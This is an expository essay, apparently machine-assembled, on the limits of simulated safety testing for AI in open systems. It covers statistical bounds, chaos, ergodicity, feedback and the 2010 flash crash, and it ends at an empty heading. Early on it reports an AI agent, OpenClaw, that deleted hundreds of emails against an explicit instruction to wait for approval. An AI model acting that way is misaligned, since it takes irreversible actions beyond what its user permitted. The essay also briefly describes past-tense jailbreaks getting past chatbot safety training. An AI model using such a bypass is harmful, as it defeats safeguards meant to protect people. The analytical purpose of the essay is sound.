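# The limits of simulation-based safety testing for AI in open complex systems

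## What a simulated safety test is and what it can show

Simulation-based safety testing means running an AI system in an artificial or enclosed environment before release and treating its behaviour there as evidence of how it will behave afterwards. Developers of driving software, trading programs, robots and AI agents (programs that carry out tasks by operating other software) all rely on it, mostly because they would otherwise discover failures on real roads and in real accounts. A *simulation* is a computer model that stands in for the surroundings in which a system will act. A *sandbox* is a bounded test environment, simulated or partly real, meant to keep the system's actions from having outside effects. The hard cases are *open systems*, whose boundary, inputs and participants nobody can list in full beforehand. Markets, fisheries, city streets and, on a small scale, a person's email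 account are all open systems.

In February 2026 Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, gave the AI agent OpenClaw access to her main inbox. OpenClaw runs on the user's own computer and can read, send and delete mail. *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great* (Goldman, 2026) reported that she had been trying the same workflow on a small test inbox for weeks and that it had worked. She told OpenClaw to suggest what to archive or delete and to do nothing until she said so, but it started deleting emails anyway. She could not stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer to kill the process. By then it had deleted hundreds of emails, according to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*.

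The language model inside an agent can take in only so much text at once. When a long session fills that space, the software compresses the earlier text to make room, which developers call compaction. Yue's explanation was that her real inbox was big enough to trigger compaction, and that her instruction was lost in the process. This is a plausible reconstruction rather than a proper investigation, and she said she might also have missed a "be proactive" instruction when she was deleting them from the agent's files.

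About a week later, the episode came up on the main stage of Mobile World Congress in Barcelona. *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that the researcher Kate Crawford asked there how anyone could make sure that such systems are "rigorously tested". Yue had tested hers on the small inbox, and another month of the same testing would probably have given her another month of good results.

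### The inference behind every test

Her reasoning had the form that all such tests share:

1. The system behaved acceptably in environment E.
2. E resembles the world in the respects that matter.
3. So the system will behave acceptably in the world.

The first line reports an observation. Testers can log it, repeat it and share the logs, but they can still get it wrong. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) treats this as a matter of internal validity, meaning whether agents that score well really have the ability in question. For instance, an agent may finish its task while ignoring a requirement to ask the user for confirmation, which testers can see in the logs but not in the score alone. The second line concerns external validity, which is whether the result carries over to the place of use. Logs from inside E cannot establish this, because it is a claim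 about both E and the world, and it depends almost entirely on whether E resembles the world.

It is hard to know in advance which similarities between a test and the real setting matter. Yue's test inbox resembled her real one in most of the ways a sensible person would check, with the same program, the same kind of job and the same instruction. But it was smaller, and size mattered only because of compaction, a process inside the agent. She would have had to suspect the failure already to think of matching the size. Engineers who know the machinery can partly address this by guessing which quantities might matter and testing extreme values, but that doesn't help with mechanisms nobody has thought of. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives an example from chatbots, in which researchers found that putting a harmful request into the past tense could get it past a model's safety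 training. It is hard to see why a tester would have thought to check verb tense beforehand.

The resulting difference between how a system performs in simulation and in the world is usually called the *sim-to-real gap*. Testers try to narrow it by making E richer. For agents that use software tools, *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) describes "mock worlds" of synthetic websites, company documents and emails, in which testers plant secrets and hostile instructions. The next step is a sandbox with its own files, network and passwords, where imitation services answer the agent's commands, so no money moves if the agent orders a transfer. The survey recommends keeping two such sandboxes, one to test whether the agent attempts unsafe actions and the other to test whether someone can induce it to bypass its controls. These methods all enlarge E, but the tester still has to think of what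 goes into it.

### Confirmed, never verified

Engineers distinguish *verification*, which checks whether a program or model meets its specification, from *validation*, which checks whether a model or test represents the real thing well enough for a stated purpose. For example, a driving simulator could run without bugs but never include a pedestrian stepping out from behind a van. It would pass verification, but it would provide no evidence about how safely a car handles that situation.

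The best-known argument that nobody can ever fully establish resemblance comes from the earth sciences. In *Verification, validation, and confirmation of numerical models in the earth sciences*, Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz (1994) discuss models of groundwater and rock chemistry, including models for a proposed nuclear waste repository at Yucca Mountain in Nevada. They use "verify" in its everyday sense of showing something to be true, which is a stricter standard than the engineer's sense. They accept that the mathematics inside a model can meet that standard, because mathematics is a closed system, but argue that the model as a whole cannot. Its inputs, such as how easily water moves through a given rock, come from scattered measurements that themselves depend on further assumptions, and its equations average out detail finer than its grid.

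Inferring that a model is right because its output matches the data commits the fallacy of affirming the consequent. Oreskes and her co-authors illustrate this with the statement "If it rains tomorrow, I will stay home and revise this paper." A visitor who finds the author at home revising cannot infer that it is raining. Quite different models can produce the same output, and two errors within a model can cancel and make it look correct. Agreement with data therefore confirms a model by degrees, more so when the observations are many and varied, but never proves it true. Oreskes and her co-authors expected the same to hold for many economic and artificial intelligence models.

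As pure logic, this argument is not very damaging, since it applies to every empirical claim, including the claim that a particular bridge will stand. The track record they cite is more damaging. Hydrologists took groundwater models that had fitted past data well and compared their forecasts with what later happened. In a review of five such audits, none of the models had predicted accurately. Sometimes the modellers had misunderstood the system. In other cases conditions changed unexpectedly, and several models had been tuned on records too short to show the range of conditions possible at the site. Five is a small sample from one field, but those models had passed the kind of check that people usually call validation.

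The practical reply is that a model only has to be good enough for a particular job, not true. US defence practice defines validation as measuring a model's accuracy "from the perspective of the intended uses of the model" (quoted in AcqNotes' *Verification, Validation and Accreditation*). The Department of Defense's *Key Concepts of VV&A* (2001) likewise ties a simulation's credibility to its fitness for the intended use. Ecologists had the same dispute, and Rykiel's *Testing ecological models* (1996) found that some treated validation as essential and others as impossible. Oreskes and colleagues anticipated the practical reply and objected that if "adequate" means adequate for meeting a regulation, somebody still has to show that the regulation is adequate.

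The reply seems right but incomplete. A simulator with crude tyre physics may be good enough for checking whether a car stops at red lights. But deciding whether a system is safe to release is a much broader purpose, and almost any feature of the world might turn out to matter for it.

One recent attempt to hold testers to a stated purpose is a taxonomy from Fujitsu Research of Europe. Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo (2026), in *AI Sandboxes*, use the word "sandbox" more widely than most, for any controlled and monitored environment that limits risk, including supervised trials in the real world. They sort sandboxes into five overlapping types:

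- simulations;
- digital twins, which are virtual copies that live data link to a real machine or plant;
- security ranges, where testers stage attacks;
- regulatory sandboxes, where an authority supervises a limited trial;
- interactive environments for software agents.

In one scheme, a tester must write down the property that held in the sandbox, the scenarios that were run, and the assumptions needed to extend the result to a specific claim about deployment. Reviewers then grade the evidence as absent, weak, moderate or strong on up to fifteen dimensions, including timing, containment and field transfer. The deployment claim can be graded no higher than the lowest grade among the dimensions it depends on.

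One of Singh and colleagues' worked examples closely resembles the case of Yue's inbox. An agent completes a high share of tasks in WebArena and ToolSandbox, two test suites made of self-hosted websites and imitation tools. The records are complete and anyone can rerun the tests, so those dimensions count as strong. Evidence that permission controls would hold on a real account is absent, so support for the claim "safe on real accounts" is also absent, whatever the agent's score. The grades are Singh and colleagues' judgements, not measurements, and they say that the rule gives no probability of safety. Still, when they graded families of sandboxes against the deployment claims people would like to make, no family reached "strong" on transfer from simulation to reality.

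### How many clean runs are enough

Even if E were a perfect copy of the world, a clean record would only put an upper limit on the failure rate. If the chance of failure in one trial is p, the chance of n trials in a row without a failure is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives the highest failure rate consistent with the record at 95% confidence. That rate is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3 and the logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p when p is small.

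If an agent completes 300 sandbox runs without a failure, its failure rate is probably below about 1%. An agent that goes on to handle 10,000 tasks a day could still fail nearly a hundred times daily without contradicting that result. The estimate comes from the rule of three, which medical researchers use to bound the risk of side effects that never appeared in a trial. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* dates the rule's first discussion in the medical literature to 1975. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thorough the detection methods were, and this matters equally in a sandbox, because a failure that the monitors miss is counted as a clean run.

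For very rare failures, the amount of testing required becomes impractically large. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the research organisation RAND, calculates how far self-driving cars would have to travel to show that they kill no more people than human drivers do. The American rate in 2013 was 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. The formula is n = ln(1 − C)/ln(R), where n is the number of miles, C is the confidence level and R is the chance of getting through one mile without a death. At 95% confidence this is the same calculation as the rule of three, and it gives 275 million miles without a single death. The report also gives the distances for stricter questions and more common harms, and how long a fleet of 100 cars would take to cover them, driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour.

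| What the driving must show, at 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries |
|---|---|---|
| A rate no worse than human drivers', with no failures on the way | 275 million miles (12.5 years) | 3.9 million miles (2 months) |
| The car's own rate, to within 20% | 8.8 billion miles (400 years) | 125 million miles (5.7 years) |
| A rate 20% better than human drivers', with an 80% chance of detecting the difference | 11 billion miles (500 years) | 161 million miles (7.3 years) |

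Google's test fleet had by then driven about 1.3 million miles without a death. By the rule of three, its true death rate could still have been about 200 times that of human drivers.

Kalra and Paddock list simulation among the methods that should supplement road testing, and a computer can run 275 million miles far faster than any fleet. But those miles are driven in E, so the 3/n bound applies only to the failure rate in E. Suppose E reproduces the world faithfully except for a share q of the situations that occur there, and the system fails in those situations at a rate r. Its failure rate in the world is then (1 − q) × (its rate in E) + q × r. More simulated driving tightens the bound on the first term but not on the second. If the simulator omits one real mile in a million, and the car has a fatal crash in one of every fifty such miles, the omitted miles alone produce 2 deaths per 100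 million miles, nearly twice the human rate, even if the car never fails in simulation.

### Independent trials, unchanging surroundings

The formula rests on two more assumptions. The first is that the trials are independent, meaning that the outcome of one gives no information about the next. Without independence, the probability of n trials with no failure need not be (1 − p)^n. Yue's agent may have sorted many messages during those weeks, but they were all in one inbox, and the failure depended on the inbox, so n was effectively 1. The 3/n approximation is too rough for so small a number, and the exact calculation shows only that the failure rate is below 95%. Trials in open systems are dependent in much the same way, because a storm or a piece of news reaches every participant at once and copies of the same software tend to fail on the same input.

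The formula also assumes that nothing changes. Strigini (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a mailing-list post defending the RAND calculation against the charge that it was simplistic, describes this condition as "invariance in a system and the way it is used". Read strictly, this means every software update creates a new system and resets the count of clean miles to zero. Engineers will want to argue that much of the old evidence still applies, and often it must, but the formula can't support that argument. The human benchmark changes too. American drivers had 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994 and 1.09 in 2013.

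A road changes slowly, and mostly for reasons unconnected with any one car. In a market or a society, people react to the AI system itself, and small differences between the test and the world can grow into large ones. A single loss may also be permanent, so an average over many test runs is a poor guide to a single real deployment.

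## What chaos, non-ergodicity and feedback do to a test result

*Chaos* means dynamics in which tiny differences in the starting state grow exponentially. Even a process as simple as repeatedly replacing a number x between 0 and 1 with 4x(1 − x) can produce it. If x starts at 0.2, the next four values are 0.64, 0.92, 0.29 and 0.82, and the sequence never settles into a cycle.

Suppose a simulation of this process starts with x wrong by one part in ten billion. Each step multiplies a small error by |4 − 8x|, which is sometimes close to 0 and sometimes close to 4. Over a long run, the error doubles per step on average. Thirty-three doublings turn 0.0000000001 into about 0.86, which is most of the available range, so the simulated value is then no better than a guess. Measuring the starting value a thousand times more precisely delays this by only about ten steps.

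The same simulation can still correctly predict how often x exceeds a given level. From almost any starting point, the share of time that x spends above 0.9 approaches 1 − (2/π) × arcsin(√0.9), or about 20%. If x were the hourly load on a power line and 0.9 the level at which the line overheats, an operator could not use the simulation to predict which hours next month would be dangerous, but could use it to predict that about one in five would be. Frequencies can therefore remain predictable even when chaos makes a system's path unpredictable. Many safety questions are about frequencies, since testers usually care more about how often a system will exceed a limit than about when.

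Weather forecasters run their model many times from slightly different starting states, each consistent with the measurements, and report the share of runs in which it rains. *Escape from model-land* (Thompson and Smith, 2019) calls sensitivity to starting states a solved problem for this reason, provided that the equations are right. As Leonard Smith points out in *Predictability past predictability present*, forecasters observe only one outcome, so they can't check a single probability. But a forecaster who gives a 30% chance of rain on several hundred days can check whether it rained on about 30% of them. A model that runs every six hours for five years produces about 7,300 forecasts to compare with outcomes. A developer about to release a new AI system has no comparable record of forecasts and outcomes for that system.

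### When the equations are slightly wrong

A simulation of a chaotic system gives the right long-run frequencies only if it uses the right equation. In the more general formula x → rx(1 − x), the number r sets how fast x grows when it is small. With r = 3.82, the sequence is chaotic and ranges between about 0.16 and 0.96. With r = 3.83, it settles, from almost any start, into a three-step cycle of 0.156, 0.505 and 0.957. A tester whose simulator used 3.83 would report that x is never between 0.6 and 0.9 once it settles, and running the simulator a million times longer would only make the tester more confident. If the true value is 3.82, the simulator's r is wrong by only about a quarter of one per cent, but x keeps returning to that range.

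*Structural model error* is an error in a model's equations or parts, rather than in its starting values. Frigg, Bradley and colleagues (2014), in *Laplace's Demon and the Adventures of His Apprentices*, use the term more narrowly, for equations of the wrong form, and would class the error in r as uncertainty about a parameter. A tester can guard against a wrong r by rerunning the simulation at 3.80, 3.81 and so on to see whether the conclusion changes, but changing r can't add a term that is missing from the equation.

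Frigg and colleagues give the example of a pond of fast-breeding fish. A modeller calculates next week's fish density from this week's density, x, using the formula 4x(1 − x). The true law mixes 90% of that formula with 10% of a slightly different one, (16/5) × x(1 − 2x² + x³). The two laws' predictions for one week ahead never differ by more than 0.005. To allow for chaos, the modeller runs the model from a set of 1,024 slightly different starting densities, much as a weather forecaster would. After two weeks and after four, the model's probabilities look much like the true ones. After eight weeks the two distributions hardly overlap, and the model gives high probabilities to densities that do not occur. Frigg and colleagues repeated the exercise with 2,048 different starting sets. At eight weeks the model's probabilities were about right in a quarter of the cases, and in almost half they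 were about as misleading as in the first example.

Even the four-week forecasts, which looked fine, lost money for a simulated casino that Frigg and colleagues had set its odds by them. Nine gamblers started with £1,000 each and had no information that the casino lacked. Every round, each gambler bet a tenth of their money on outcomes within a fixed band of probability. After 2,500 rounds, seven of the nine had at least ten times their starting money. In 2,048 runs, one from each cloud, a casino that started with £1 million usually went bankrupt within a few rounds and never lasted beyond about 40.

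In the simulation, the casino could stay in business by treating every outcome as at least 20% likely. The same rule would exclude most safety claims, because safety tests are usually meant to show that some harm is much less likely than that.

One imaginary pond proves little about other systems, so Frigg and colleagues also rely on general mathematics. A system is structurally stable if a small change to its equations changes its trajectories only a little. Stephen Smale showed in 1966 that some systems have no structurally stable system near them. Frigg and colleagues infer that anyone who forecasts with a nonlinear model should first have to argue that the model is structurally stable. They admit they have no rigorous proof that the probabilities from a slightly wrong model must drift away from the true ones.

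The "hawkmoth effect" is the damage that structural error in a model does to its forecasts, named by analogy with the butterfly effect of chaos. *An Antidote for Hawkmoths* (2017) argues that for model error to ruin forecasts faster than chaos does, it would need counterparts of the properties that make chaos so destructive, and that a lack of structural stability does not obviously supply them. A lack of structural stability means only that some slightly different system has trajectories that no small distortion will turn into the original's. The two systems' trajectories might take eight weeks or eight million years to diverge.

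In *The adventures of climate science in the sweet land of idle arguments*, Winsberg and Goodwin (2016) reply to the argument on behalf of climate science, its presumptive target, and distinguish two very different readings of its scope. According to a review of Winsberg's later book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, some of his reasons for thinking most climate science "immune" to worries about the butterfly effect come from that paper. Climate projections are mostly about averages over decades, so they are more like predicting how often x exceeds 0.9 than where x will be at step 33.

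On the narrower reading, the two sides' positions are fairly close. Frigg and colleagues object mainly to forecasts such as a set of British projections that gave probabilities for the hottest day in central London in 2080, and they say their argument casts no doubt on the reality of human-caused climate change. In their pond example, the true and modelled distributions look alike again by week 32. But such a recovery is not guaranteed. Changing r from 3.82 to 3.83 alters the long-run frequencies themselves, so the difference persists however long the system runs.

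Modelers therefore have to find out case by case how much damage a structural error does, and their ability to do so depends on outcomes arriving in time to correct the model. Thompson and Smith distinguish "weather-like" tasks, where the same model makes hundreds or thousands of forecasts that people can compare with what happened, from "climate-like" tasks, where there may be only one forecast and no chance to check it beforehand. They count forecasting the exchange rate at tomorrow's close as weather-like, and forecasting how the euro would react if Greece left the currency as climate-like.

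Weather models contain structural errors, but they still give useful probabilities. Thompson and Smith work with the START Network, a group of humanitarian charities, on using forecasts to release money before a disaster. They found that heatwaves in Pakistan could be forecast with reasonable confidence several days ahead, which left enough time to act.

Without such checks, modellers are left in what Thompson and Smith call model-land, where people judge simulations against other simulations. A more detailed simulator may not solve this problem, since they report that extra detail can make a model less accurate, because each addition interacts with everything already there and makes the model harder to tune. They prefer to judge a simulator by its past forecasts, and by expert judgement where those are lacking, rather than by how realistic it looks.

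Releasing an AI system usually involves both kinds of task. Predicting how often a delivery robot will get stuck on a kerb is weather-like, because the robot will meet thousands of kerbs and each encounter tests the prediction. Predicting whether the first large fleet of a new kind of agent will set off a financial panic is climate-like, and a simulator's good record on kerbs is no evidence that it can predict this correctly.

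### Many short runs and one long one

A correct frequency can still be misleading if it describes many test runs and the user lives through only one. A process is *ergodic* if the average over many parallel runs equals the average over one long run. Test suites measure the first average, usually resetting the system for every run, while a deployed system has a single history in which earlier losses affect what happens later.

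*The Ergodicity Problem in Economics* (Peters, 2019) uses a coin game to show how far apart the two averages can be. A player's wealth grows by 50% on heads and shrinks by 40% on tails. The average of 1.5 and 0.6 is 1.05, so the mean wealth over all players grows by 5% a round. After two rounds, the four equally likely results are 2.25, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.36 times the original stake. Their mean is 1.1025, which matches two rounds of 5% growth, but three of the four results are losses.

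One head and one tail, in either order, multiply a player's wealth by 0.9, so a player who gets about equal numbers of each loses about 5% a round. If everyone starts with £100, then after 100 rounds the mean is about £13,000, the typical player has about 50 pence, and only one player in seven is ahead. A simulation that reported mean wealth would make the game look highly profitable.

For safety, the more important case is an *absorbing state*, a state that a system cannot leave, such as bankruptcy or extinction. An agent might have a 0.1% chance each day of an irreversible failure, like wiping the only copy of a company's records. In one-day tests it looks 99.9% safe, but its chance of going 1,000 days without that failure is 0.999^1000, or about 37%. A thousand one-day runs contain as many agent-days as one 1,000-day run, but the simulator restores the records before each run, so a failure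 in one run doesn't carry over to the next.

The calculation is easy once the daily failure rate is known, but short tests are a slow way to learn it. By the rule of three, a developer who wants 95% confidence that an agent has at least a 95% chance of lasting 1,000 days needs about 58,000 one-day runs without a failure. Daily resets also hide problems that build up over time, such as the loss of Yue's instruction, which she blamed on a long session. Running full 1,000-day episodes would expose some of these problems, but each run would cost much more.

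Which average matters depends on who bears the losses. A firm with 1,000 such agents, each working for a different client and failing independently, can expect about one disaster a day and can insure against it. The firm's average doesn't help the client whose records are lost. Peters makes the same point about his coin, where the mean describes the result for a group whose members pool their winnings. A country with one electricity grid has no such group to share its losses with.

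Peters used the coin game to argue for a much broader claim, that expected utility theory, the standard economic account of choice under risk, wrongly assumes that wealth is ergodic. Economists objected strongly. In the theory, a person assigns each possible outcome a subjective value, or utility, weights the utilities by their probabilities, and chooses the option with the highest total. Doctor, Wakker and Wang (2020), in *Economists' Views on the Ergodicity Problem*, answer that this requires no assumption about time, because it also applies to a single choice. The theory also doesn't commit anyone to accepting the coin game. Daniel Bernoulli proposed in 1738 that the utility of money grows with its logarithm. Under that assumption, the game lowers expected utility by about 0.05 a round, so a person with those preferences turns it down.

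Peters recommends judging such gambles by their average growth rate over time, but Doctor and colleagues have a counterexample to that too. In each round, process A always divides a person's wealth by 1,000. Process B usually multiplies it by 10, but has a one in 10,000 chance of multiplying it by 10^(−200,000), which is effectively zero. Measured in powers of ten, A's average growth is −3 per round and B's is about −19, so A is better by Peters's rule. But after three rounds, starting with $10,000, A leaves less than half a cent, while B leaves $10 million with a probability above 99.9%. Almost anyone would rightly choose B for three rounds. Over 10,000 rounds, however, the chance of hitting B's disaster is about 63%, and the earlier gains are far too small to undo it, so the choice depends on how long the process will run.

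Toda (2023), in *'Ergodicity Economics' is Pseudoscience*, adds that the growth rule is neither new nor a real rival to expected utility theory. He traces the rule to work from the 1950s and compares it with expected utility theory on how much of one's wealth to hold in a risky asset. The growth rule sets this share at the asset's expected extra return divided by the square of its volatility. Expected utility theory divides that share by a number for the person's aversion to risk, so the two agree exactly when that number is 1, which is Bernoulli's logarithmic case.

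These objections seriously weaken Peters's case against economics but not his arithmetic, which the economists do not dispute. The mean over many runs can grow while nearly every individual run shrinks, and a small chance of permanent failure adds up over a long deployment. Testers can deal with this without a new theory of choice. It would mostly be enough to report the chance of surviving the whole intended period of use and let the people at risk decide whether it is high enough.

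### Surroundings that respond

In all these examples, the surroundings follow the same rule whatever anyone does. *Feedback from deployment* is a change in the surroundings caused by a system's presence or by people's response to it.

Suppose an app advises drivers which of two roads to take. Road A takes 10 + 40s minutes, where s is the share of drivers using it, so the trip takes 10 minutes when the road is empty and 50 when everyone uses it. Road B is wide and always takes 25 minutes. The developers test the app on 1% of drivers, sending all of them down Road A, which is otherwise empty.

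| Share of drivers on Road A | Time on A | Time on B | Average for all drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10.4 minutes | 25 minutes | 24.9 minutes |
| 18.75% | 17.5 minutes | 25 minutes | 23.6 minutes |
| 37.5% | 25 minutes | 25 minutes | 25 minutes |
| 90% | 46 minutes | 25 minutes | 43.9 minutes |

The trial correctly shows that the advice saves each user almost 15 minutes when 1% of drivers get it, and more trial days at 1% would confirm this. The advice saves time because few people are following it. If the developers then give the same advice to 90% of drivers, each of them loses 21 minutes.

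Perdomo and colleagues formalized the general problem in 2020 as *performative prediction*. In their framework, θ stands for a model's parameters and D(θ) for the data the world produces once that model is in use. Ordinary testing measures the model's error on data from before its release, but its error on D(θ) is what matters afterwards. A model is performatively stable if retraining it on D(θ) gives θ again, and performatively optimal if no other model would have a lower error on the data its own release would produce.

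The stable share of drivers on Road A can differ from the best share. When 37.5% of drivers take Road A, both roads take 25 minutes, so the app has no reason to redirect anyone and its advice is stable. But the average journey is then no shorter than if Road A did not exist. The average journey is shortest at half that share, 18.75%, but an app that keeps learning from its data will not stay there, because Road A still looks faster and the app will send more people down it.

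Retraining may not reach the stable point. An app that sends 90% of drivers to whichever road was faster yesterday, and 10% to the other, will switch back and forth forever. Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated retraining converges to a stable model if the world's response to the model is weak enough, specifically if ε < γ/β. Here ε measures how far the data shift when the model's settings change, γ measures how sharply the training error curves around its minimum, and β measures how quickly the slope of that error can change.

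The drivers in this example only follow advice, but people also form expectations and change their plans in advance. In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas used this to criticise the statistical models that governments used to evaluate economic policy. Modellers had fitted them to decisions people made under past policies, and a new policy gives people a reason to decide differently. For example, past data might show unemployment falling whenever inflation rises. If a government then raises inflation to create jobs, workers and firms come to expect higher prices and build them into wages, and the extra jobs disappear. A simulator that learns other traders' or drivers' habits from old records has the same weakness, because those people were not yet dealing with the new system.

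A test can also become part of a feedback loop. Charles Goodhart observed that statistical regularities in monetary policy tended to break down once authorities used them for control. In *Why machines will still not rule the world*, Landgrebe and Smith (2026) apply this to AI benchmarks, whose scores lose their meaning as developers train and select models to raise them. The same could happen to any simulator used both to train a system and to test it.

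Simulation can still capture some feedback. Developers who knew the formula for Road A could have simulated it with 90% of drivers as easily as with 1%. They could also have learned the formula by releasing the app in stages. Road A takes 10.4 minutes with 1% of drivers and 14 minutes with 10%, and a straight line through those two points gives the correct 46 minutes at 90%. Real roads tend to jam suddenly, so the line might become inaccurate well before 90%. A staged release also exposes real people to the app's effects at every stage, and it will not reveal responses that only appear at scale, such as residents of Road A persuading the council to close it.

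Weather forecasters mostly avoid this difficulty. A heat warning may keep people indoors and reduce deaths, but it does not change the temperature, so the forecaster can still compare the forecast with the thermometer.

### Whether such systems can be modelled at all

A more radical view is that no one will ever be able to model complex systems well enough, however much data and computing power they have. Jobst Landgrebe, a biochemist and mathematician who founded an AI company, and the philosopher Barry Smith defend this view in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, as part of a case against human-level AI. They argue that such an AI would have to emulate the human brain and nervous system, that this would require a mathematical model that can predict the system's behaviour, and that such models are impossible for complex systems like the brain. The last premise matters most for simulated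 testing because it would also cover markets and ecosystems.

Landgrebe and Smith use "impossible" to mean ruled out by mathematics itself. Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, objects that they show only that artificial general intelligence is impossible in practice with current mathematical techniques. Physicists sometimes reply instead that brains are physical systems and that a powerful enough computer could simulate any physical system. Landgrebe and Smith answer that we would first need the equations and the starting state, which for a brain would cover roughly 10^26 interacting particles and the surroundings they exchange energy with. This is a fair answer, but it concerns what people can find out, which is closer to Rapaport's practical impossibility than to a mathematical one.

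Non-ergodicity is central to Landgrebe and Smith's argument. Simon (2023), reviewing their book, lists it among the properties by which they define complex systems, and their 2026 paper uses Peters's coin game to explain it. But anyone can model that game perfectly, down to the share of players who will be ahead after 100 rounds, so non-ergodicity alone does not make a system impossible to model. Landgrebe and Smith warn that this simple case does not carry over to real complex systems. Their argument depends on a different premise, that the situations a system meets after release do not come from the same distribution as the data its makers used to train and test it. If so, a low error in testing does not guarantee a low error after release. This is a serious problem for any simulated test, but its severity varies because some distributions shift much less than others.

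Daily weather forecasts work even though the atmosphere is chaotic, constantly takes in energy from outside and never comes to rest, so complexity alone does not defeat prediction. In *Why machines do not understand*, Landgrebe and Smith (2023) accept that these forecasts work, and call a weather forecast a partial emulation of the actual weather. In *Reality cannot be turned into mathematics*, they also allow predictive models of "small portions of reality", but deny that the climate can be reliably predicted for the next hundred years.

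With that concession, the claim can no longer settle whether a particular safety test is good enough. It rules out only models that are "synoptic and adequate", meaning good enough to engineer a system that emulates intelligence. A tester needs only a partial model that gets the relevant behaviour right for a stated purpose, and weather forecasters have shown that this is possible for at least one complex system.

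Weather forecasters could show that their forecasts were reliable because the physics of the air stays the same from one day to the next, and because they learn within days whether each forecast was right. A developer who simulates a market has to model traders who will adapt to the new system, and can compare the simulation with the traders' actual response only once the system is trading.

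## The flash crash of May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share prices fell by 5 to 6% within minutes and recovered almost as quickly, with no economic news to explain either move. Computer programs placed many of the orders, each following rules its owner had chosen beforehand. Regulators and economists have since reconstructed the trading almost second by second, so it is possible to ask what testing those programs in advance could have shown.

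### How the market worked

The crash began in the E-mini, a futures contract on the S&P 500 index of large American companies. A *futures contract* sets a price now for a trade at a later date. The E-mini settles in cash at $50 times the index, so its buyer gains $50 for every point the index rises and loses $50 for every point it falls. A fund that owns shares can sell E-minis as a hedge, because the seller gains when the index falls.

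The exchange keeps an *order book*, a list of standing offers to buy or sell at stated prices. Someone who wants to sell at once gets the highest price a buyer has offered. If that offer doesn't cover the whole sale, the rest goes to the next highest, and the price falls. *Liquidity* is the ability to trade large amounts quickly without moving the price much, and it depends on how many offers are waiting in the book.

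*Market makers* supply liquidity by offering to buy and sell all day, for a small margin on each trade. They keep their holdings low because a sudden fall in price could cost them more than they earn from those margins. High-frequency traders do something similar by computer, within thousandths of a second. Neither group was obliged to keep trading in the E-mini when it became dangerous.

### From 2:32 to 3:00

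The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulate American stock and futures markets, published a joint report five months later. MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) reproduces most of the report's summary.

Worries about Greek government debt had unsettled the markets since morning. By 2:30 p.m. unfilled buy orders for E-minis had shrunk from nearly $6 billion to $2.65 billion. At 2:32 the fund company Waddell & Reed, which the regulators did not name, began selling 75,000 E-minis worth about $4.1 billion to hedge shares it owned. It used a program that aimed to sell 9% of the volume traded over the previous minute, "but without regard to price or time".

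High-frequency traders were among the first buyers. They built up a net holding of about 3,300 contracts, close to the most they normally keep, and between 2:41 and 2:44 they sold about 2,000. Arbitrageurs, who profit from price differences between markets, also bought. They bought cheap E-minis and sold the equivalent in shares or in SPY, a fund that tracks the same index, so share prices fell too. The E-mini and SPY each lost about 3% in those four minutes.

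With few other buyers left, the high-frequency traders began passing contracts among themselves. In the 14 seconds from 2:45:13, they traded over 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings. Unfilled buy orders fell to about $58 million, less than 1% of the morning's level, and the price dropped another 1.7%.

At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stopped E-mini trading for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied and then rose, while Waddell & Reed's program kept selling until about 2:51.

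The worst minutes for individual shares came after that pause. Many firms' trading systems had stopped automatically because prices had moved too far, and staff had to work out whether their data were wrong or some catastrophe had happened. Many firms cut back their offers or withdrew. This left "stub quotes", offers at absurd prices that market makers post only to meet a duty to quote, and orders to sell at any price were filled at those prices. For example, Accenture shares traded at $39.98 at 2:46, at one cent at 2:49 and at $39.51 at 2:50 (Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin, *The Flash Crash*, 2016).

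By 3:00 p.m. most prices were back to normal. That evening the exchanges cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 p.m. levels.

### A loop of working parts

The regulators' account contains a feedback loop:

1. The selling program sells contracts to high-frequency traders.
2. They reach their holding limits and sell the contracts on, often to each other.
3. Every resale adds to the trading volume.
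4. The program sells a fixed share of volume, so it now sells faster.
5. The price falls and buyers retreat, so each new contract changes hands more often before someone keeps it.

A simplified calculation shows how sensitive such a loop is. Suppose other people trade 10,000 contracts a minute whatever happens, and each contract the program sells changes hands k times within the minute before it reaches a buyer who keeps it. If the program sells S contracts in one minute, total volume is 10,000 + kS, and the program sells 9% of that volume in the next minute.

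| Times each contract changes hands (k) | Time to sell 75,000 contracts | Pace at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76 minutes | 990 a minute |
| 5 | 47 minutes | 1,600 a minute |
| 9 | 20 minutes | 4,700 a minute |
| 20 | 6 minutes | 37,000 a minute |

The pace of selling levels off when k is below about 11. Above that, 0.09 × k is greater than 1, and sales keep accelerating until the order is finished. A developer who replayed the program against recorded trading would not have seen this, because recorded volume doesn't respond to the program.

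No part of the loop had to malfunction for prices to crash. The program sold in proportion to volume, and the high-frequency traders kept their holdings small. The arbitrageurs kept futures and shares in line, which spread the fall from one market to the other. Firms' systems paused when prices crossed their limits, and stub quotes met market makers' duty to quote. CME Group (2010), which runs the exchange, said that its own controls "operated as designed", and nearly everyone else's seem to have done so too.

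These programs would have passed verification, but the selling program relied on an assumption that failed on 6 May. Selling in proportion to volume is a reasonable way to avoid overwhelming a market as long as high volume means many willing buyers. That day, much of the volume came from the same contracts being traded repeatedly.

### What the fast traders did

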